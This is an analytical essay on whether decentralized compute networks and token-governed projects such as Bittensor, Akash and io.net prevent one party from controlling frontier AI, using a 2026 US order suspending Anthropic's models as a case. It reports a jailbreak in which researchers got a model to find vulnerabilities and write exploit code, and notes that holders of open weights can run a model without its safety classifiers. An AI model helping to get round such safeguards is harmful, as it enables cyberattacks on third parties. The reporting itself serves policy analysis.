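# Decentralized compute networks and token-governed AI: do they stop one party from controlling frontier AI?

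## What it would take to stop one party from controlling AI compute

A decentralized compute network pools computers from many separate owners to train or run artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these networks pay the owners in tokens, which are tradable units recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Some also let token holders vote on the rules. Since 2023, the people building these networks have argued that no single company or state could control AI made this way. Their argument is about compute, the processing power AI uses, and especially about frontier workloads, which are training runs or large deployments at the scale of the most capable AI systems of their time.

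Few parties own compute on that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the American and Chinese share of frontier compute at about 90% and notes that almost every other state gets frontier AI through cloud services and programming interfaces. Whoever owns the machines can close a customer's account or put its own projects first, so owners gain power over firms and governments as these come to depend on frontier AI. But wide access makes it necessary to monitor what people do with powerful systems, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes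 that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe. Letting a regulator decide who gets access doesn't remove the worry either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favors using compute as a lever for AI policy, but warns that a central authority over large amounts of compute would itself concentrate power.

### A ledger with a hundred members

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes blockchains as tamper-evident digital ledgers that a community keeps jointly, usually with no bank, company or government in charge.

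Suppose a hundred people own graphics cards, the chips that do most AI work, and want to rent them to strangers without trusting a company to keep the accounts. They keep a shared ledger instead and create 1,000 tokens on it. One member, an early backer who paid for the software, takes 510 tokens. The other ninety-nine share the remaining 490, about five each.

Dana, a student, buys five tokens to rent a card for one night. She sends them to a smart contract, a program on the ledger that follows its rules automatically. The contract holds her payment until the job finishes, then passes it to the card's owner. Before the payment enters the ledger, validators check that Dana has the tokens and has not already spent them. Members become validators by locking up tokens, known as stake. Validators earn fees for checking honestly and can lose some of their stake for cheating. On networks built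 for AI, they may also score the quality of other participants' work, and validators with more stake usually have more influence.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that heavy computation has to happen off the ledger, because every validator repeats every calculation on it, which multiplies the computing required. Dana's job runs on one card in one member's spare room, while the ledger holds the payment for it. A blockchain can therefore make the accounts very hard to falsify or block, but the card's owner can still shut the job down.

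Now the members vote on doubling the club's rental fee, with each token counting as one vote. All ninety-nine small holders vote against, but the backer votes in favor and the proposal passes 510 to 490. Allen and colleagues call this system "inherently plutocratic". The practical reason for counting tokens is that counting accounts would reward whoever opened the most. Anyone can open many accounts, and an open ledger doesn't show which of them belong to the same person.

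Some organizations have tried to reduce large holders' power through quadratic voting, which gives each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. The backer's 510 tokens then yield about 23 votes, while the other members have about 220 between them. But the backer can split the tokens across 510 accounts and cast 510 votes, and if everyone else does the same, the result is 510 to 490 again. Quadratic voting helps only where someone can verify that each voter is a distinct person, and the available methods for that are imperfect.

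A further weakness, which matters more for AI, is that a smart contract cannot control what the hardware runs. It can raise the fee by itself because the fee exists on the ledger, but it cannot stop a card in a spare room from running a model that the members have voted to ban. Allen and colleagues suggest a partial fix in which developers would put up stake and lose it if they could not prove that they had trained a model as the vote required. The methods for producing such proofs are still far from what the most advanced models would need.

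### Three kinds of project

Dana's club is a marketplace. Akash and io.net are real examples, and in both a customer rents machines and chooses what to run on them. This suits some jobs better than others. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips working in parallel over very fast links, whereas Allen and colleagues note that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can serve DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model with 671 billion learned numbers. (That is one running copy, which is a long way from a service with millions of users.)

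Other networks train a single model on machines in different places, which exchange compressed updates infrequently enough to use ordinary internet connections. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that public discussion often conflates. In distributed training, one organization runs the job across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, while in decentralized training, many parties contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. As of mid-2025, they judged that no training system was fully decentralized. Even when the machines belonged to strangers on several continents, a single server might still merge everyone's updates, or one organization might still assign the tasks and monitor the machines.

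The last kind of project is an organization that token holders govern by voting, usually called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. A DAO may own no machines. Its members can vote on spending, fees or software. In the AI projects that have tried this, members have mostly voted on network settings and had little say over the models. One project can combine all three forms. For example, Bittensor, a group of separate AI markets that share one token, includes rented compute and joint training, and gives influence to those who hold and lock up its tokens.

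For someone who fears that one party will control AI compute, a compute marketplace may offer another machine to use, while a token vote may give them a say over a rule. Calling both "decentralized" hides this difference, and a lot of the disagreement about these networks seems to come from using one word for both.

### Consent and supply

Unilateral control is one party's power to start, direct or stop a workload without anyone else's agreement. There are two separate ways to limit it.

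Under joint consent, a workload cannot run unless several independent parties agree. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes perhaps the simplest version, a computer that will not execute a program until several users have entered their passwords. It also suggests why rivals might accept such an arrangement. Two institutes, each nervous about the risks the other might take, could trade some control over their own systems for some control over the other's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to AI chips, which would begin a large job only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons already have a similar lock, which more than one authorized person must open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes another method, in which each party holds a different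 part of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that nobody can run it alone.

Shared cryptographic control of frontier training runs is still only a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of controlling AI hardware, places this one in the lowest category, "speculative", and finds no prototype. Nobody has settled who the signatories should be or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

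The number of signatures a lock requires matters as much as having the lock. If all five of five parties must sign, no one can start a job alone, but each of them can block it alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same objection, that a veto can concentrate enormous power in whoever holds it. Requiring three of the five to sign avoids this, because it then takes three parties to start a job and three to block it. In general, where *k* of *n* parties must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block. These counts assume that the parties are independent, so five keys held by one company's employees count as one party.

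Alternative supply is the availability of comparable compute or models elsewhere when one supplier refuses or shuts down. Users need no one's permission to switch. If one card owner turns Dana away, she can rent from another, and only that owner has to agree to what she runs. Similarly, a user who loses access to a company's private model can download an open model's weights and run them on any suitable machine. The substitute is somewhat worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Whether that counts as comparable depends on the user's purpose. Each set of open weights also usually comes from a single company, which can choose not to release the next one.

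A system can provide either protection without the other. If three governments built one enormous data center whose chips started only when all three had signed, its use would require joint consent, but a researcher whose project one government refused would have nowhere else to go. Dana's marketplace gives her a hundred possible suppliers but doesn't require joint consent, so no one outside the deal can stop her from running something dangerous on the card she rents.

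The two can also undermine each other. The three governments' lock becomes much less effective once someone opens a comparable data center without one. Ansari sees the same weakness in current policy. Cloud companies can and do refuse customers, but a refused customer may move to a provider in a less regulated country. Regulators see this as evasion, but for the customer it is the protection that decentralized networks advertise, and I don't see how a network could offer it only to customers who deserve it.

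Counting chips does not show how much alternative supply exists, because the same five companies own most of the world's AI compute, even though Epoch AI thinks that most of it probably does not go to the leading frontier developers. Counting data centers does not help much either. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centers capable of supplying a frontier run, even when they spread it over several sites.

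### Owners, managers and six control points

Ownership is a poor guide to control, even in ordinary companies. A firm might have ten thousand shareholders, none holding more than 1%, and one chief executive who chooses the projects, signs the leases and keeps the passwords. The shareholders can vote to replace the directors at the annual meeting, but they cannot stop a training run that the chief executive starts tomorrow. Selling the shares to another ten thousand people would not change that. Token holders are in the same position when a small team runs the network from day to day.

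OpenAI owns almost none of the machines it uses, but it decides what to train on them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Each could withdraw its own part of the capacity, which gives the suppliers some power to stop OpenAI's work.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a firm from a commons, a resource that its users govern together, by who can change the rules. A firm's owners decide, whereas in a commons most of the people affected by the rules can help change them. By that test, a token vote looks more like a shareholders' meeting than a commons, because a heavy user with few tokens has little say and an investor who never uses the network may have a great deal.

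Any network has six control points, meaning places where one party could decide, and it is useful to ask who could act alone at each one. Dana's club could fail at any of them.

| Control point | What one party might do alone | How it could happen in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Switch off or withhold the hardware | Most of the cards turn out to stand in one rented building, and the landlord cuts the power |
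| Admission | Decide who may take part | The founder keeps the list of approved members |
| Scoring and pay | Decide whose work earns tokens | The backer's stake outweighs every other validator's |
| Software changes | Rewrite the rules or halt the network | One programmer holds the key for updates |
| Weights | Run, copy or withhold the model | One member stores the only complete copy |
| Outside services | Cut off something the network cannot replace | A storage company closes the account that holds the job files |

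A permissionless network admits anyone who meets published technical conditions, while a whitelisted network admits only participants the organizer has approved. Even in a permissionless network, whoever scores the work has a lot of influence over who stays. Many networks pay participants in newly created tokens, called emissions, and a validator with enough stake can direct those payments to some participants and away from others, who will probably leave even though no one expelled them.

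The people who vote on a network's software may not be the ones with the power to act on it. Allen and colleagues point out that many DAOs keep their funds in wallets that a few trusted people must sign for, and many have a security council that can overturn a vote. Such a council can stop a thief who has bought enough tokens to win, but it can also overrule legitimate voters. If several independent people must sign, the network's money or code is under a form of joint consent, but the signers have no control over a model running on somebody's GPU.

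Weights differ from the other five because they are easy to copy. Once a complete set is public, no one, including the former owner, can withdraw it, refuse access to it, or make later users ask for consent.

Outside services are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a network's description of itself. Chips are the hardest to replace. Ansari names TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as the dominant makers of advanced logic chips as of 2023, and their most advanced production depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments already restrict exports of both the chips and the machines. Control over this supply takes effect slowly. The technology for remotely switching off a chip after its sale still needs research, so a network can keep using the chips it has, but a government or manufacturer can keep it from getting the next generation.

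## What proponents have claimed since 2023, and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The complaint behind decentralized AI is older than the current boom. In *Bittensor*, the white paper for the network of the same name, Rao objects that "a small set of large corporations control access to the best artificial intelligence". An early version, *BitTensor*, dates from 2020. Most of what proponents have said since 2023 builds on the same objection.

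Rao's remedy is a market. Participants score one another's AI work, a shared ledger records the scores, and the network pays new tokens to whoever scores well. A group could cheat by giving its own members high scores, so Rao multiplies each participant's reward by a consensus factor, *C*. It depends on *s*, the share of all stake belonging to people who have given that participant any score at all:

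*C* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − 0.5)))

A participant scored by holders of 20% of the stake keeps about 5% of its reward, while one scored by holders of 80% keeps about 95%. A small clique that votes only for itself therefore earns little. But if a single investor held 80% of the stake, that investor's favorites would keep about 95% of their rewards, and participants backed only by the other holders would keep about 5%. Rao acknowledges this and assumes that no group holds a majority of the stake.

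### The claims from 2024 to 2026

*Incentivizing Intelligence*, a later paper by Bittensor's founders, Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana, and colleagues, describes much the same market. In April 2024 Steeves told Fortune (2024) that the rise of centralized tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta had validated the project. By then the investment firms Polychain, Digital Currency Group and dao5 had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Bittensor's token, TAO, which gave them a direct interest in other people believing the argument.

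Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was more cautious. In a January 2024 essay, he divided the uses of AI in crypto into four kinds: AI as a participant in a blockchain system, as an interface to the system, as part of its rules, and as the thing people use the blockchain to build. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024), he thought AI participants were the easiest to get right and a single decentralized AI that other applications could trust was the hardest, though he saw promise in the latter for AI safety.

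Blockworks' *It's Vitalik's birthday today* adds that a DAO would govern both the training of the model and access to it, and would pay contributors. The model and its training data would stay hidden, so that attackers could not study them for inputs that fool the system. Hiding them with cryptography could multiply the computing needed for some layers of the model by 200. Buterin stands to gain if AI projects use Ethereum, but in January 2026 he called voting by token holders inefficient and vulnerable to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

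Emad Mostaque left Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in March 2024 to work on decentralized AI. That November he spoke about it at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference (Mostaque (2024), in *Open + Decentralized AI*).

The boldest claims came from start-ups that wanted to pool computers for training. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, written for Pluralis, a company developing the method, Long (2024) concedes that volunteers alone would not supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could do about 350 exaFLOPS. Long therefore proposes paying contributors in tokens, as Bitcoin pays its miners. In 2022 the miners' machines drew about 17 gigawatts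 on average, some seventy times what Meta's chips would draw. Long concludes that a token network could assemble far more computing power than any company and might therefore train the best models.

Long has to make the comparison in watts because Bitcoin mining doesn't use the kind of arithmetic that AI training does, and the specialized machines that do most of the mining cannot train a model. Bitcoin shows that people will buy and power a great many machines in return for tokens, but not that they could get enough AI chips, which the largest companies are also trying to buy.

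Long also thinks pooled training could compete on price, since scattered machines need no data center cooling and can sit near cheap sources of power, but he considers price less important than the quality of the model. Gensyn, a start-up building a network for this kind of training, gives cost more weight in *GPT@home*. It argues that idle devices would compete with cloud companies for most training jobs and push prices down. It adds that token networks can gather computing power "several orders of magnitude greater" than the largest planned clusters, and that people could own part of the models they help create.

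Two other start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, were working on pooled training at about the same time. Nous reported that its method, DisTrO, could cut communication between machines by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Gensyn, though sympathetic, noted that nobody had yet confirmed this.

By the end of 2025 the argument had reached ordinary investors. In *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, a research note for the asset manager Grayscale, Moore (2025) called decentralized alternatives "essential" as capital and decision-making in AI became more concentrated, and described them as a route to "open ownership". Moore also reported that Grayscale had filed papers for a Bittensor trust. Fortune (2025) noted that a Grayscale vehicle for investing in Bittensor had just begun trading in the United States. Grayscale belongs to Digital Currency Group, an early buyer of TAO. The group's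 founder, Barry Silbert, also launched Yuma, which was supporting about 60 Bittensor subnets by late 2024. Silbert told Fortune (2024) that "blockchain scares people away", so Yuma was playing down the crypto side.

In a 2026 interview with Fintech Blueprint, Yuma pointed to a 72-billion-parameter model trained on Bittensor and to a coding agent said to rival Anthropic's Claude at a fraction of the cost. It also called the concentration of AI in OpenAI and Anthropic a systemic risk. Yuma earns money from Bittensor as a validator and an asset manager. Covenant AI, the team led by Sam Dare that organized the training of the 72-billion-parameter model, has since left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network.

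### Four testable claims

Nearly everyone quoted here would profit if the argument caught on, which is a reason to check their claims against what the networks have done. They mostly make four claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute | Gensyn, Long, Yuma | Compare the full price of the same job on the network and at a cloud company |
| Frontier-scale training | Gensyn, Long | Compare finished models with the best ones of the same date |
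| No single point of control | Rao, Long, Grayscale | Look for a party that could act alone at any of the six control points |
| Shared ownership | Long, Gensyn, Moore | Find out who holds the tokens and the weights, and what holders can decide |

The claim about control is the hardest to test because proponents use it to mean two different things. Long promises both "decentralized governance" of models and guaranteed access to them, but access is not guaranteed if the governors can refuse a use. The two promises also conflict over who should hold the weights. Guaranteed access works best when many people have complete copies, while Buterin's design, in which a DAO decides who may use the model, works only if nobody can take a complete copy. A network might keep either promise, but it is hard to see how it could keep both for the same model.

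### The order of June 12, 2026

Proponents now most often cite an event that was unrelated to any token network. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United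 States, including the company's employees.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The two sides gave different reasons for the suspension. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). He did not explain which military uses he meant. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns a defined set of countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

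Anthropic understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the result made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

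The legal basis was also in doubt. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other specialists questioned whether the power applied, since a person who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the model itself. A company challenged the order in court on June 23. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

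Access returned in stages. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline. Access to Mythos 5 was still returning more slowly for foreign partners.

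By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

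### What proponents made of it

Within days, Jones (2026) called the sequence of events "the entire argument for decentralized AI" in *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, an article for the crypto site Brave New Coin. Zach Pandl, Grayscale's head of research, named Bittensor as the main opportunity. According to BeInCrypto's *Grayscale Named Its Decentralized AI Pick*, the reasoning was that investors were reconsidering their exposure to centralized AI companies and that Bittensor's distributed design made it more resilient.

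Jones reports that the price of a token rose about 30% within twelve hours of the news, and BeInCrypto reports a rise of nearly 30% for TAO over five days. These rises are evidence about what traders expected other people to buy. TAO's price can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of new tokens it issues each day, from 7,200 to 3,600, and Grayscale's analysts told investors that this alone could push the price up.

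The June suspension does support the complaint about central control. Everybody lost access to Fable 5 after one department sent a letter to Anthropic. This included customers who used the model through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, because Anthropic controlled access on all of them. A network of a thousand machines would have the same weakness if a single company controlled the model they ran.

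Openly released weights are harder to recall because people who download them have their own copies of the model. Lutnick used a kind of order that is sent by letter to a particular company, and no single company controls the copies once thousands of people have downloaded them. US export rules also make an exception for widely disseminated software, and published weights would probably fit that exception more easily than a model on a company's servers.

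A government could still stop the next release. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* raises the possibility of China restricting its own models in the same way, which would cut American companies off from some of the best open ones. People would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall behind newer models.

None of this requires a token, because a company can publish weights on an ordinary website and a user can run them on a rented machine paid for by credit card. In June, most people who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models, all run by companies, were worse for some purposes, but they were available that evening.

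Token networks had much less to offer. Yuma's showpiece, the 72-billion-parameter model, took a small fraction of the compute of a frontier run to train and is about a ninth the size of DeepSeek-R1, which a single Chinese company had published in January 2025. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but neither Jones nor BeInCrypto identifies a model on Bittensor that could have replaced Fable 5. The network's machines could have run Fable 5 itself only if Anthropic had provided the weights.

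If hundreds of independent owners had been running Mythos 5 when Lutnick wrote his letter, the order would probably have failed. But a justified recall would have failed too, if the Amazon researchers had found something truly dangerous. Some of Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers, and anyone with the weights could run the model without them. The network would have protected users against losing the model, but it would also have let people use the model without anyone's consent.

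Under a joint-consent arrangement in which Mythos 5 could run only when three of five parties had signed, the Commerce Department, as one signer, could not have stopped it alone. But if three of the other four signers were American companies, the department could have ordered all three to refuse, which would have been enough to block the model. Signers under the same government do not act independently when that government gives the order, and neither do the owners of a network's machines if they are all under one government.

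Anthropic's proposal comes closer to joint consent than anything Grayscale offered. In its statement on the night of the order, the company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. A developer and a government would then both have to agree before a frontier model went on sale. Either could still stop the sale alone, so customers would be no safer from another suspension like the one on June 12 unless the law limited the grounds for refusal.

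## Renting machines through a token marketplace: Akash and io.net

Akash and io.net rent out machines that belong to independent owners. Akash runs its market on a blockchain, while a company runs io.net's market on its own servers.

### One job on Akash

Suppose Dana, the student from the hundred-member club, wants to run an open language model on Akash overnight. She writes a short file listing the software, the chips and memory it needs, and the most she will pay. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, she then submits the request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about five ACT, which are credits worth roughly a dollar each. She can get ACT with a credit card or by destroying AKT, the network's token.

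Her order stays open for about five minutes. Machine owners, whom Akash calls providers, usually bid within two. Each bid requires a refundable deposit, because free bids would let anyone flood the market, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* In the documentation's example, three providers ask for 9,000, 8,500 and 9,200 millionths of an ACT per block. A block is a batch of ledger entries, and Akash adds one about every six seconds, or 600 an hour. If Dana takes the lowest bid, she pays

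8,500 × 600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5.10 ACT an hour,

or about $51 for a ten-hour night. (The bids are illustrations, not market prices.)

Accepting the bid creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine. Dana sends the detailed instructions, called the manifest, directly to the provider, so they never appear on the blockchain. The provider's machine then downloads and starts her software, usually within a minute.

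The network's software pays the provider every block from Dana's deposit, which sits in an escrow account. If she deposits 60 ACT and closes the lease after ten hours, she gets 9 ACT back. If the escrow runs out, the job stops at once, and Akash sends no warning. The payments continue as long as the lease is open, even if the machine is doing nothing useful. If it froze at 2 a.m. and nobody closed the lease until 8 a.m., Dana would pay about $31 for the six hours it was frozen.

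Akash began using ACT in March 2026. Before that, customers could pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Javed's *Akash Network*, the project's report on early 2026, acknowledges that these payments weakened demand for AKT even as usage grew. Now each purchase of computing destroys some AKT. This gives token holders a stake in the rental business, but rentals worked before the change.

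### What the provider can see and switch off

In a standard deployment, the provider can read the job's memory, including the model's weights and everything Dana types. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that customers had relied on the provider's reputation, on audits, and on the assumption that operators had little time or reason to look. A customer can restrict an order to providers that a particular auditor has approved, but anyone on the network can act as an auditor, so the approval's reliability depends on who gave it.

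In July 2026 Akash introduced an optional mode in which the processor encrypts the job's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Osuri acknowledges that asking for an encrypted machine does not prove that you got one. Proof requires remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on its own state and the customer checks the report against known good values. Osuri's demonstration, with a small Llama model, skipped this step, and Akash was still building the tools for it. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the fast links between GPUs are also unencrypted, which matters when a model is too large for one GPU. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* still labels the feature experimental.

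A provider can still close the lease or shut down the machine when a job is encrypted, but it knows less about what it has agreed to run. If it cannot look inside a job, it can refuse a customer but has no good way to refuse a particular use of the machine. Encryption that would let a hospital send patient records to a stranger's computer would also hide a project that the stranger would have stopped.

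### Capacity and revenue in 2026

Akash is small. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 58 providers, 583 active leases and 84 GPUs in use, according to the research firm Messari, as reported by the crypto news site TokenPost. The crypto exchange MEXC, summarizing the same research, gives 334 available GPUs and utilization of about 34%. But 84 is only 25% of 334, so capacity is probably counted differently in the two reports. Most of the GPUs were idle on either count. In May, AMBCrypto reported 61 providers and 217 available GPUs, citing a dashboard of network statistics.

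These numbers are hard to reconcile with Akash Network's claim of more than 1,000 GPUs deployed and 60% average utilization in 2025. Some of the difference may be a real decline, and some may come from counting every card deployed at any time in the year.

Customers spent $253,250 on Akash leases in the first quarter of 2026, 45% less than in the quarter before. That is about $2,800 a day, against a daily high of more than $13,000 in February 2025. The number of new leases rose 27% to 43,540, so revenue per new lease fell from about $13 to $6. MEXC suggests this was because jobs were smaller or price competition was fierce. The $5 million that Javed headlines for the same quarter is the total customers have ever spent on Akash. CoreWeave, a conventional GPU rental company, had a $104 billion backlog of orders in August, about 20,000 times that total (Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael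 Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

The price claim is harder to judge. Akash advertised savings of 70–85% on inference (running a finished model) compared with Amazon's SageMaker. If customers could get those savings with no drawbacks, most of the cards probably would not have stood idle while CoreWeave was sold out. Osuri says cost was never the obstacle for customers with sensitive data or valuable weights, because their compliance rules did not let them risk a leak by trusting an unknown operator.

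### Which jobs fit

Inference is one of Akash's main uses. Javed reports that AkashML, Akash's managed inference service, was processing 1.7 billion tokens (here, fragments of text) a day through OpenRouter, which lets developers choose among many model suppliers. Customers also host AI agents on Akash, and students at a Yale hackathon used it to train small gesture-recognition models in parallel.

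A marketplace suits work that divides into independent pieces. Different machines can answer different users' questions or render different frames of a film. Fine-tuning, which is training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, often fits on one machine. If a machine fails, the customer reruns only the piece it was working on. But distance still matters when users expect quick answers. In a 2025 report labeled "Unlocked by io.net", Blockworks Research judged that fully decentralized real-time inference at scale remained elusive and that most work on such networks could tolerate delays.

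A large synchronized training run is a much worse fit. Each chip works on part of the data, and the chips must combine their results every few seconds before any of them can continue, so the slowest connection delays the rest. A machine that drops out can also interrupt the run. If each of Akash's 58 providers had an independent 1% chance of dropping out on a given day, a run that needed all of them would have a 44% chance (1 − 0.99^58) of an interruption that day. Akash also has far too few chips for such a run. At the end of 2025, it was still planning the direct hardware access it wanted to offer for large-scale training.

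### The GPUs that did not exist

io.net appears far larger. Own Your Mind, a site that rates crypto projects on decentralization, gives it 327,000 verified GPUs in more than 138 countries, though this doesn't show how many have customers. An earlier io.net count turned out to be almost entirely false.

In spring 2024, io.net had just raised $30 million at a billion-dollar valuation and was preparing to launch a token. Suppliers expected to receive some of the tokens for connecting GPUs, even if nobody rented them. Anyone who could make one computer look like a hundred could expect to collect a hundred rewards. Faking many participants in this way is called a Sybil attack, and it works for the same reason as splitting tokens across many accounts in a quadratic vote.

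On April 27, Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, posted four different counts of io.net's GPUs, which Chainspot reproduces. The highest was 564,306, and another, 69,415, never seemed to change. Shkreli counted 11,107 by hand from the network's public listing and found 7,648 when he tried to rent them. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli was planning a rival product, but others also had trouble verifying the company's numbers, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*.

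io.net's staff already knew about the fakes. Ahmad Shadid, the chief executive, wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a single spike, as The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports. Some suppliers had used virtual GPUs, which software makes look like real ones. Others had exploited leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear in the public listing. Community notes in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* describe one way the team caught them: it sent heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banned those that could not finish.

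The company's tests first cut the count from more than half a million machines to 120,000 "verified" ones, but cheats had got into that count as well. Shadid's final number was about 12,000 real, active GPUs, or 2% of the highest count. An executive known as Hushky said the network served tens of thousands of compute hours a month. Running nonstop, 12,000 GPUs would supply about 8.6 million GPU-hours a month. If Hushky meant GPU-hours, customers were using around 1% of the capacity at most.

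Shadid postponed the token launch and promised to test every device and publish the logs, according to Coinlive. io.net's guide *What is Proof-of-Work?* describes the current test. Every hour, each device must solve a puzzle by finding a number that produces a required pattern, such as a certain number of zeros at the start. Finding the number takes far more computation than checking it. io.net also checks the device's memory, because a card with less memory can sometimes solve the puzzle as fast as a more expensive one. The test can take up to 15 minutes of each hour. A device that fails may lose its rewards, and genuine devices occasionally fail by chance.

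Passing the test shows that a chip with roughly the advertised power was there at the time, but not that it did a customer's job. A supplier could pass and then answer a customer's questions with a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer had paid for. An Akash governance proposal, available on Polkachu, treats proving that the hardware is real and set aside for the network as a separate problem from proving that a program ran correctly. A customer can get some evidence that a program ran correctly by sending the same job to two providers and comparing the results, but this doubles the cost, and the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips.

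Ordinary cloud companies could cheat in these ways too, but they are identifiable, bound by contracts and have reputations to lose. A network that pays strangers needs a technical check to replace some of that trust, especially when it pays them for having machines. On Akash, most customers would quickly notice if a nonexistent machine won their order, because nothing would start. But Akash's token holders have also approved a "Provider Incentive Program" to maintain GPU capacity. Paying for capacity whether or not anyone rents it attracts the kind of fraud io.net had.

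### Who owns the machines, and who votes

Akash Network's *Core Concepts* defines a provider as "a data center offering compute resources". Individuals with suitable hardware can also join, and in February 2026 Akash began admitting owners of gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 through its Homenode program (Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* (2026)). An Akash lease ties a job to one provider, so if that provider's data center is hit, the job stops and its owner has to restart it elsewhere unless a backup was already running. This weakens Javed's argument that if a data center in the Middle East is hit, machines in Seoul and Frankfurt will keep running and immediately absorb the loss.

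Own Your Mind describes Akash's largest planned expansion, which would put more machines in commercial data centers. The network itself would own them, and vetted operators would run them. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* gives the target as 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, more than twenty times the 334 GPUs available in early 2026. If Akash managed to buy them, those few operators would run almost all of its computing power.

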